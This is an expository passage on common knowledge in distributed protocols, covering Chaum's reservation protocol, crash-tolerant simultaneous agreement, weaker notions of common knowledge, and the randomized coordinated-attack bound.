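Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's model of Chaum's protocol belongs in the last row of the table. Its participants move in lockstep, each taking one action per step, and with perfect recall they always know which round it is. Every participant observes every reservation result. When a result appears, everyone's local state changes in the same step, as common knowledge requires.

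These are assumptions of the model, and Chaum's cryptography does not provide them. The coins hide who contributed what, but they do not ensure that announcements arrive, or arrive on time. The Herbivore system runs the protocol over the Internet, where packets can get lost. Without further assumptions about delivery, Theorem 5 applies, and the announcements cannot make collision freedom common knowledge in Herbivore.

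Even a small chance of missing a result does damage. Suppose there are three participants, and each may miss at most one of the three reservation results. A participant notices when it has missed one, but the others do not. The participants request slots 1, 2 and 3, and in fact everybody sees all the results, which are 1, 1, 1. Consider the end of the reservation phase:

| Situation | Requests | What matters in it | Who cannot distinguish it from the next |
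|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1, 2, 3 | Everyone sees 1, 1, 1 | Participant 1 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3 | Participant 2 has missed the first result and sees ?, 1, 1 | Participant 2 |
| Third | 0, 2, 3 | Participant 3 has missed the second result and sees 0, ?, 1 | Participant 3 |
| Fourth | 1, 1, 3 | Participants 1 and 2 have collided in slot 1 | |

The chain ends in a collision, so it is not common knowledge that all slots are free. In the actual situation, everyone knows that they are free. Everyone also knows that everyone knows it (E²), because two results of 1 are enough to rule out a collision among three participants. But the next level, E³, fails. If a participant could miss all three results, E² would fail as well.

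Individual decisions are fairly robust to this loss, because a participant that transmits only when it knows its slot is free can stay silent if it has missed too much, and so never causes a collision. Joint behavior is more fragile. In the third situation, suppose only participants 1 and 2 have seen all the results, 0, 1, 1. Under the conservative rule, participant 2 transmits, but participant 3 stays silent because it cannot rule out that the other two are also in slot 3. Everyone then sees a result of 0 for slot 3. Participants who assume that no result goes missing will read this 0 as participant 3's message, even if its message was 1.

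In the version where empty slots take no time, participant 3 does not know whether slot 2 takes up a round, so it cannot tell whether its own turn is the first transmission round or the second. If it guesses wrong, it may transmit during participant 2's turn.

### Agreement despite crashes

Participants do not need a perfect network to reach common knowledge. In *simultaneous Byzantine agreement*, they have to agree on a value even though some of them may fail. Each starts with a preferred value, and the requirements are:

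- All participants that have not failed decide in the same round.
- They all decide on the same value.
- At least one participant started with this value.

Van der Meyden mentions the fair release of stock market information and the control of an aeroplane's moving parts as applications. The name "Byzantine" comes from a story about treacherous generals, but researchers also use it when participants fail only by crashing. A participant may still send some of its messages in the round in which it crashes, but sends nothing afterwards.

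As in coordinated attack, each participant that decides must know that the others are deciding too, so a decision requires common knowledge. The group that needs this knowledge is indexical, meaning that it consists of whichever participants have not crashed.

Theorem 5 does not apply in the setting of Alpturer and colleagues because messages can go missing only in limited ways. They assume synchronized clocks and a known limit on delivery times, so all participants work in rounds. A message fails to arrive only if its sender has crashed, and at most t of the n participants can crash. Removing messages one at a time therefore uses up the possible crashes, so the chain cannot always reach a run without messages.

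In the FloodSet protocol, every participant keeps broadcasting all the values it has seen. A round is *clean* if all surviving participants receive messages from the same senders. At most t participants can crash, so at least one of the first t + 1 rounds has no crash and is therefore clean. After a clean round, all survivors have seen the same set of values, and their sets remain identical from then on.

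Suppose there are four participants and at most one can crash. Participant 1 starts with 0 and the others with 1. Participant 1 crashes in the first round, and its message reaches only participant 2. Participant 2 has then seen 0 and 1, while participants 3 and 4 have seen only 1. Nobody else can crash, so participant 2's next message reaches both of them. After two rounds, all three survivors have seen 0 and 1, and they decide on the smaller value, 0.

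By the end of round t + 1, the survivors' sets are identical in every run. So if one survivor has seen a 0, they all have, and each knows that somebody started with 0. By the induction rule, this is common knowledge among them.

If up to n − 1 of the n participants may crash, n − 1 rounds are enough. Either one of these rounds had no crashes, or a participant crashed in every round and only one is left, so disagreement is impossible. Participants running FloodSet can therefore decide after M rounds, where M is the smaller of t + 1 and n − 1.

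### More crashes, earlier decisions

Dwork and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, worked out how many rounds a simultaneous decision takes for each pattern of crashes. When no participant crashes, no protocol can guarantee such a decision in fewer than M rounds, however much information the participants exchange. They can sometimes decide sooner if some of them crash.

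Crashes delay a clean round the longest when they are spread out, one per round. If several participants crash early and the survivors can tell, fewer crashes are left to disrupt later rounds. For each round k, let d(k) be the number of crashes the survivors could identify by pooling what they know (that is, by distributed knowledge). The *waste* is the largest value of d(k) − k over the whole run, starting from 0 at time 0. The number of rounds before the earliest possible decision is M minus the waste.

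For example, with six participants and at most three crashes, M is 4. If three participants crash in the first round before sending anything, the waste is 3 − 1 = 2, so the survivors can decide after two rounds. No more crashes are possible, so the second round is certain to be clean. If nobody crashes, the participants must wait four rounds because they cannot rule out crashes they have not noticed.

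### Deciding early with less information

The fastest protocols in theory are *full-information protocols*, in which participants send each other everything they know in every round. The amount they have to store grows exponentially. Shortcuts exist when participants can fail only by crashing, but Alpturer and colleagues point out that if participants can fail both to send and to receive messages, deciding as early as possible requires solving NP-hard problems, for which no efficient method is known.

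Practical protocols therefore exchange less. Alpturer and colleagues ask how early participants can decide with the information that they do exchange, and give exact answers for several protocols. In each case they work out when it becomes common knowledge among the survivors that somebody started with a certain value:

- **FloodSet.** Participants exchange only sets of values. They can decide after M rounds and never earlier.
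- **Counting FloodSet.** Counting the latest round's messages helps only a participant that has heard from nobody else. Remembering the counts from earlier rounds brings no further improvement, although it does help if participants are allowed to decide at different times.
- **Vectorized FloodSet.** Participants record who started with which value and pass on only what is new. If a participant lacks β of the starting values, and β is at least 2, it can decide β − 1 rounds before FloodSet would.
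- **SendWaste.** In this new protocol, each participant estimates the waste by subtracting the round number from the number of messages missing in that round. Participants send each other their highest estimate so far and decide after M minus this estimate rounds.

Alpturer and colleagues prove that SendWaste never decides more than one round later than the protocol of Dwork and Moses, which is as fast as any protocol can be. SendWaste's messages stay the same size regardless of t, the maximum number of crashes, while those in the older protocol grow in proportion to t.

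The extra round is sometimes unavoidable with so little information. Take six participants again, of which three crash in the first round. Each of the three might fail to send anything, or each might fail to reach just one survivor, a different one in each case:

| Crashes in the first round | FloodSet | Vectorized FloodSet | SendWaste | Dwork and Moses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 rounds | 4 | 4 | 4 |
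| Three participants send nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three participants each fail to reach one different survivor | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, each survivor misses only one message in the first round, so its estimate of the waste is 1 − 1 = 0. Together, the survivors could already identify all three crashes. In the protocol of Dwork and Moses, they exchange the names of the crashed participants, so they all learn this by the end of the second round. In SendWaste, they exchange only numbers. Each survivor notices three missing messages in the second round, which gives an estimate of 3 − 2 = 1, and decides after the third round.

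### When deciding early slows down the others

All these protocols implement the same knowledge-based program, in which an agent decides on a value as soon as it knows that the survivors have common knowledge that some agent started with it. Van der Meyden investigates when such a program leads to the earliest possible decisions for a given exchange of information. A protocol is an *optimum* if, in every run, it decides at least as early as any other protocol with the same exchange. The weaker standard, *optimal*, requires only that no other protocol with the same exchange decides earlier in some runs and later in none.

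He proves that the program yields an optimum if participants keep a reliable record of whether they have decided, and if their messages do not depend on whether they have decided or on what. If their messages may reveal that they have decided, but not on which value, he can prove only that the program yields an optimal protocol.

His counterexample has four participants, of which up to three may be faulty. Faulty participants don't crash, but they may fail to send some of their messages. In the first round, participants 1, 2 and 3 fail to send their messages to participant 1. Because participant 1 doesn't receive its own message to itself, it discovers that it is faulty.

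The version of the program for such failures uses common belief. Participant 1 may decide on a value if it knows that, *provided it is not faulty*, the non-faulty participants have common belief that somebody started with this value. Participant 1 knows that it is faulty, which makes the condition trivially true, so it decides at once. In this example's protocol, a participant that has decided sends only empty messages.

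The others therefore never learn about the failures. Participant 4, the only one that is not faulty, cannot distinguish this run from one without failures and cannot decide before round 4. If participant 1 had delayed its decision, it could have reported in round 2 that participants 1, 2 and 3 were faulty. Participant 4 would then have known that it had no other nonfaulty participant to agree with and could have decided in round 3.

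## What can a protocol use in place of common knowledge?

Two results of Halpern and Moses seem to rule out much of what computer networks do every day. Participants can act at the same moment only if they have common knowledge that they are doing so, but if timing is even slightly uncertain, nothing new can become common knowledge. Yet the sites of a distributed database agree on transactions, and people who shake hands on a deal treat it as common knowledge from then on.

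Halpern and Moses raise this apparent paradox themselves and answer mainly that few tasks require perfect simultaneity, so a weaker kind of shared knowledge is usually enough. They also argue that participants can sometimes safely act as if a fact were common knowledge. If messages can get lost, a protocol may have to accept a small probability of failure instead.

### Weakening "everyone knows"

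The weaker kinds of knowledge build on another definition of common knowledge. As the muddy children showed, a public announcement of a fact m puts everyone in a situation X in which they all know both that m is true and that they are in X:

> X is true exactly when E(m and X) is true.

Several statements solve this equation, including one that is never true. Common knowledge of m is the weakest solution, meaning that every other solution implies it. Logicians call this the *greatest fixed point*. Replacing E with something weaker gives a weaker kind of common knowledge:

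| Kind of common knowledge | What replaces "everyone knows p" | What the network must provide | What participants can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Everyone knows p at some point in an interval of length ε that includes the present | Arrival times that differ by at most ε | Act within ε of each other |
| Timestamped | Everyone knows p when their own clock shows T | Delivery before any clock shows T | Act at T on their own clocks |
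| Eventual | Everyone knows p at some time in the run | Certain delivery, with no time limit | All act sooner or later, or none do |
| Concurrent | Everyone knows that p is true at some moment compatible with what they have seen and with the order of messages | Certain delivery, with no time limit | Act at points that could have been simultaneous |

The induction rule works for each of them. If p always implies a weaker version of "everyone knows p", then p always implies the matching kind of common knowledge of p.

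### Acting within ε of each other

Suppose everyone on a channel receives each message between L and L + ε after someone sends it. Halpern and Moses call ε the *broadcast spread*. For example, let L be 10 milliseconds and ε be 2 milliseconds, and suppose a participant sends a message at time 0. Let p be the statement "someone has received the message".

1. Nobody receives the message before 10 milliseconds, and everyone has it by 12. So once one participant has received it, the others do so within 2 milliseconds.
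2. Whoever receives it knows p. From the first arrival onwards, there is therefore always a 2-millisecond interval around the present in which everyone knows p at some point.
3. By the induction rule, p is ε-common knowledge from the first arrival onwards, and so is the fact that someone sent the message.

If everyone acts as soon as they receive the message, they act at most 2 milliseconds apart, whatever the value of L. The message could take a day, as long as all the copies arrived within 2 milliseconds of each other.

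Fagin, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Common knowledge revisited* (1996) that if events at different participants always happen within a time ε of each other, the events are ε-common knowledge when they happen. They also prove the converse, that participants who act when they know a fact is ε-common knowledge always act within ε of each other. The two generals could therefore coordinate an attack to within an hour if every messenger arrived within an hour. General A would send the order and attack immediately, and General B would attack when the messenger arrived.

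Participants may disagree during the interval. When the sites of a database commit a transaction at slightly different times, two people who query different sites may get different answers. Halpern and Moses call this a "window of vulnerability".

A fact can also be ε-common knowledge at a time when it is false. Suppose everyone has an accurate clock and ε is one minute. In a one-minute interval around noon, everyone knows "it is before noon" at the start and "it is not before noon" at the end, so both are ε-common knowledge at noon, although the first is false by then. Collision freedom in Chaum's protocol does not have this problem, because the participants choose their requests before the first round and never change them.

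The protocol could use ε-common knowledge on a network where every announcement reaches everyone with spread ε. A participant can calculate a slot's reservation result once the last announcement for that slot arrives, so all participants can do this within ε of each other. Therefore, if z is 0 or 1, once the first participant has all the results, it is ε-common knowledge that all slots are free. But Halpern and Moses prove that messages cannot create ε-common knowledge if delivery times have no upper limit.

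### Using each participant's own clock

Participants often care more about the order of steps than about real time. Suppose the clocks of R2 and D2 differ by at most δ, and messages between them take at most ε. R2 sends a message that includes its sending time t and a guarantee that it will arrive by T = t + ε + δ on both clocks. When R2's clock shows T, R2 knows that D2 will know about the message by the time D2's clock shows T, and D2 knows the same about R2 when D2's clock shows T. This is called *timestamped common knowledge*.

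The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks. If they always agree, it is ordinary common knowledge at time T. If they differ by at most δ, it implies δ-common knowledge. If the only guarantee is that each clock shows T at some time, it implies only eventual common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses note that the number of a round or phase can serve as the clock reading. This suits the two-phase protocol, whose participants may finish the reservation phase at different moments. If no announcement gets lost, each participant has the full results when it finishes the phase. It can then start transmitting with timestamped common knowledge of the results, where the timestamp is "end of the reservation phase".

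### Acting sooner or later

If a channel delivers every message to everyone but has no time limit for delivery, whoever receives a message knows that all the others have received it or will. The message is then *eventual common knowledge*. This is enough for agreement protocols in which participants may decide at very different times, as long as one working participant's decision guarantees that all the others eventually decide the same way.

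Even this is impossible if the channel can lose messages. Suppose that the generals never attack if no messages arrive, and that whenever one attacks, the other must eventually attack too. Halpern and Moses prove that neither can ever attack. The proof removes the last message, as it does for a simultaneous attack. If the generals could attack, there would be a run in which both attack after the fewest possible messages. Suppose B receives the last of these. A would attack even if that message and all later ones were lost, so B would eventually have to attack too, after fewer messages than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

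This result also explains why the definition uses a fixed point. If every messenger gets through and the generals keep confirming forever, they eventually reach E^k for every k. "Everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know…" is then true to any finite depth. But the generals still don't have eventual common knowledge, since no number of confirmations lets them attack safely.

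However, participants can use a lossy line to coordinate stopping. Halpern and Moses describe a protocol in which R2 and D2 have synchronized clocks and each sends "OK" at time 0. At each later time k, a participant sends another "OK" only if it has received k so far. If a message fails to arrive within one time unit, the intended receiver stops sending, so the other participant notices one unit later. The failure is therefore ε-common knowledge with ε equal to one unit, and both could shut down a machine within one unit of each other. The generals cannot coordinate an attack this way because the protocol uses silence as the signal to act, and they must not attack when no messages arrive.

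### Common knowledge "as I send" and "as you receive"

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose changing the definition of common knowledge so that each participant's knowledge is tied to an event that the participant can observe. A message is common knowledge between Alice when she sends it and Bob when he receives it if Alice knows when she sends it that Bob will know when he receives it that Alice knew it when she sent it, and so on without end.

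They prove that information becomes common knowledge in this sense exactly when the events *co-occur*, meaning that in every run either all of them happen or none do. The time between them does not matter. If a carrier pigeon always arrives, seven to eight hours after it leaves, its note is common knowledge between the sender at departure and the receiver at arrival. If the pigeon might get lost, the two events do not co-occur, and the note is not common knowledge.

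In their main example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each must start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives after one to two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks, so under the traditional definition, it is not common knowledge before sundown that conditions are good, and by then it is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, it is. The plan is for the first general to start preparing when she sends the emissary, and for the second to start when the emissary arrives.

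Gonczarowski and Moses acknowledge that finding the plan in simple cases like this doesn't require epistemic logic. They also prove a general result for a family of such games in which a failed attack carries an infinite penalty. No matter how the generals learn about the conditions and communicate, they do best if each starts as soon as they have common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both are starting early enough.

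Gonczarowski and Moses say that their definition resolves the paradox. It explains how people can have an agreement in common without ever learning of it at the same instant, but it does not make simultaneous action any easier. The generals in the example can attack together only because both can see the sunset.

### Replacing time with the order of messages

If participants have no clocks and messages can take any amount of time to arrive, nobody can tell which events at different places happened at the same moment. *Concurrent common knowledge* (Panangaden and Taylor, 1992) therefore replaces real time with cause and effect. One event comes before another if the same participant went through them in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them.

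A *consistent cut* takes one local state from each participant in a run, and if it includes the receipt of a message, it also includes the sending. For example, suppose participant 1 passes a token to participant 2. If we combine 1's state before sending the token with 2's state after receiving it, there appear to be two tokens, although there was only ever one. This is not a consistent cut, because it includes the receipt but not the sending. As far as the participants can tell, any consistent cut could have been the state of the whole system at a single moment.

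A fact p is *concurrent common knowledge* when all participants know that, at some consistent cut that includes their present state, both p and this concurrent common knowledge are true. One protocol that achieves this needs channels that deliver every message in the order sent:

1. A participant that knows p, and can keep it true for the time being, sends a marker to all its neighbours and then records its own state.
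2. Everyone else, on receiving a marker for the first time, sends it on to their other neighbours and then records their state.
3. Nobody receives anything between sending markers and recording.

The recorded states form a consistent cut. If participant 1 sends the token after recording its state, the token cannot overtake the marker, so participant 2 has already recorded its own state when the token arrives.

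A second protocol works even if messages can overtake each other. The initiator asks the others to stop sending ordinary messages, waits for all their replies, and then tells them to resume. Among ten participants who are all directly connected, this protocol can work with 27 messages, while the marker protocol may need up to 90. But the second protocol interrupts ordinary traffic for longer.

This kind of knowledge suits *snapshots*, which record the state of a whole system while it keeps running. For instance, a snapshot will show any deadlock that existed before it began, and any deadlock it shows will still exist when the snapshot ends. The token may be in transit and so missing from all the recorded process states, so the best-known snapshot algorithm, by Chandy and Lamport, also records the messages in each channel.

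Panangaden and Taylor show that concurrent common knowledge neither implies eventual common knowledge nor follows from it. Suppose one participant sends another a single message, which is sure to arrive but may take arbitrarily long, and gets no reply. "The message has arrived" becomes concurrent common knowledge, because there is a consistent cut just after the sending and the receipt. But the sender never knows that the message has already arrived, so it should not use concurrent common knowledge to decide on an action that is safe only after the arrival.

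Concurrent common knowledge also does not determine the order of updates from different sources. If two participants each broadcast a change to a shared file, different copies may apply the changes in different orders. Timestamped common knowledge can prevent this, but the known protocols for it take two rounds of messages and suspend other traffic.

### Acting as if a fact were common knowledge

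A designer may prefer to keep the ordinary notion of common knowledge and let participants assume it slightly too early. R2 could treat its message as common knowledge as soon as R2 sends it, and D2 could do the same on receiving it. If the message takes ε seconds to arrive, R2's assumption is false for those ε seconds.

Halpern and Moses call such an assumption *internally knowledge consistent* if there is a subset of the runs with two properties:

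- Whatever the participants assume is true in all of these runs.
- Every local state that a participant can have in any run also occurs in one of these runs.

No participant can then ever find evidence against the assumption. For R2 and D2, the subset consists of the runs in which the message arrives immediately. If the two shared a clock and the message stated its sending time, D2 could detect a delay, and the assumption would no longer be consistent.

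Falsely assuming common knowledge can harm participants even if they can never detect the error. If an attack succeeds only when both divisions strike at exactly the same instant, it fails when one strikes slightly early, even if neither general can tell who struck first. The generals can safely assume common knowledge only if their success does not depend on differences they cannot observe.

### Measuring time in larger steps

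Small differences in timing also disappear if a model divides time into large enough steps. Suppose the muddy children take 8 to 10 milliseconds to understand their father. They understand him at different times in a model with one-millisecond steps, but if each step is a whole round of questions and answers, they all understand him in the same step and therefore have common knowledge of what he said.

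Fagin and colleagues give a test for when a designer is justified in getting common knowledge by choosing a coarser clock. The designer specifies what the protocol is supposed to achieve, then checks whether it also achieves this in the more detailed model. In the muddy children puzzle, the children are supposed to answer yes if they know that they are muddy and no otherwise. A child who sees k muddy children answers no to the first k questions and yes after that. This strategy works in both models, provided that in the detailed one no child hears another's answer before giving its own and the father waits for all the answers before asking again. If the children also had to answer simultaneously, a designer using the coarse model would wrongly conclude that they could.

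Gonczarowski and Moses object that it is unclear how widely such "as if" reasoning applies, because economists have found cases where small departures from common knowledge change the result considerably. With the test by Fagin and colleagues, a designer can resolve this objection for one specification at a time, but still has to analyse the detailed model.

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's model of Chaum's protocol is also coarse, with all participants moving in lockstep. If every announcement reaches everyone before the next round begins, a more detailed model would give the same results and the same transmissions, so the coarse one is good enough for studying collisions. It is less suitable for studying anonymity because it leaves out small delays. A participant that took slightly longer to calculate its announcement when sending a message could be identified by the delay. The coarse model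 also fails if announcements can get lost, because a longer time step allows for late announcements but not for missing ones.

### Accepting a small chance of disagreement

Over lossy channels, two generals can still coordinate if they accept a small risk that only one of them attacks. In 1996, Varghese and Lynch published an algorithm for this that uses random choices. The generals exchange messages for R rounds, and an adversary decides in advance which messages get lost. The algorithm must meet three conditions:

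- If either general does not want to attack, neither attacks.
- If both want to attack and every message arrives, both attack.
- Whichever messages get lost, the probability that only one general attacks is at most some small number d.

It works as follows:

1. General A picks a secret number from 1 to R at random, called the *key*, and includes it in every message.
2. Each general keeps an *information level*, which starts at 0. In every round, they send each other everything they know, including their levels. A general who hears that the other has reached level m moves up to level m + 1. (In a larger group, m is the lowest level among the others.)
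3. After R rounds, a general attacks if he knows the key, knows that both want to attack, and has a level at least as high as the key.

The two levels never differ by more than one, because a general can reach level m + 1 only after hearing that the other has reached m. For example, suppose there are ten rounds, both generals want to attack, and all messages arrive in the first six rounds. In round 7 only A receives a message, and after that nothing arrives. A finishes at level 7 and B at level 6:

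| Key | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 7 | Attacks | Does not attack |
| 8 to 10 | Does not attack | Does not attack |

They disagree for only one of the ten possible keys. In general, the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, prove that information levels measure nested knowledge. Let q be the statement of what each general wants. A general i has level m exactly when K_i E^(m−1) q is true but K_i E^m q is false. A general therefore attacks when his nested knowledge is deep enough for the key. If the required depth were fixed, the adversary could let through just enough messages for only one general to reach it. A random key prevents this, but only because the adversary cannot read the messages. An adversary that could read them would make the generals disagree every time.

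Varghese and Lynch had also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a probability of disagreement below 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum close it by raising this bound to 1/R, so the algorithm is the best possible. For two generals who both want to attack, the argument goes like this:

1. If no messages arrive, each general has to allow that the other does not want to attack, so both attack with probability 0. If all messages arrive, both attack with probability 1.
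2. Compare a run in which exactly the messages of the first r rounds arrive with one in which B also receives A's message in round r + 1. A sees no difference and attacks with the same probability in both. In the second run, B's probability can exceed A's by at most d, because otherwise they would disagree too often.
3. B cannot distinguish the second run from one in which all the messages of the first r + 1 rounds arrive. So in that run, B's probability is at most d higher than A's was after r rounds. The same is true with the roles swapped.
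4. Each additional round therefore raises the probability of attack by at most d. It has to rise from 0 to 1 in R rounds, so d is at least 1/R.

When an adversary chooses which messages are lost, reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds, and reducing it to one in a million takes a million rounds. If each message were instead lost independently with probability 10%, A could send six copies of the order and attack, and the chance that B received none of them would be one in a million.

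Even a weak guarantee of delivery may help a great deal. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a network in which at least one message is sure to get through in every round. For this network, they prove only that the probability of disagreement after R rounds is at least a constant times 3^−R. For ten rounds, that is the constant divided by about 59,000. They note that Varghese and Lynch's algorithm still works on this network but may no longer be the best.
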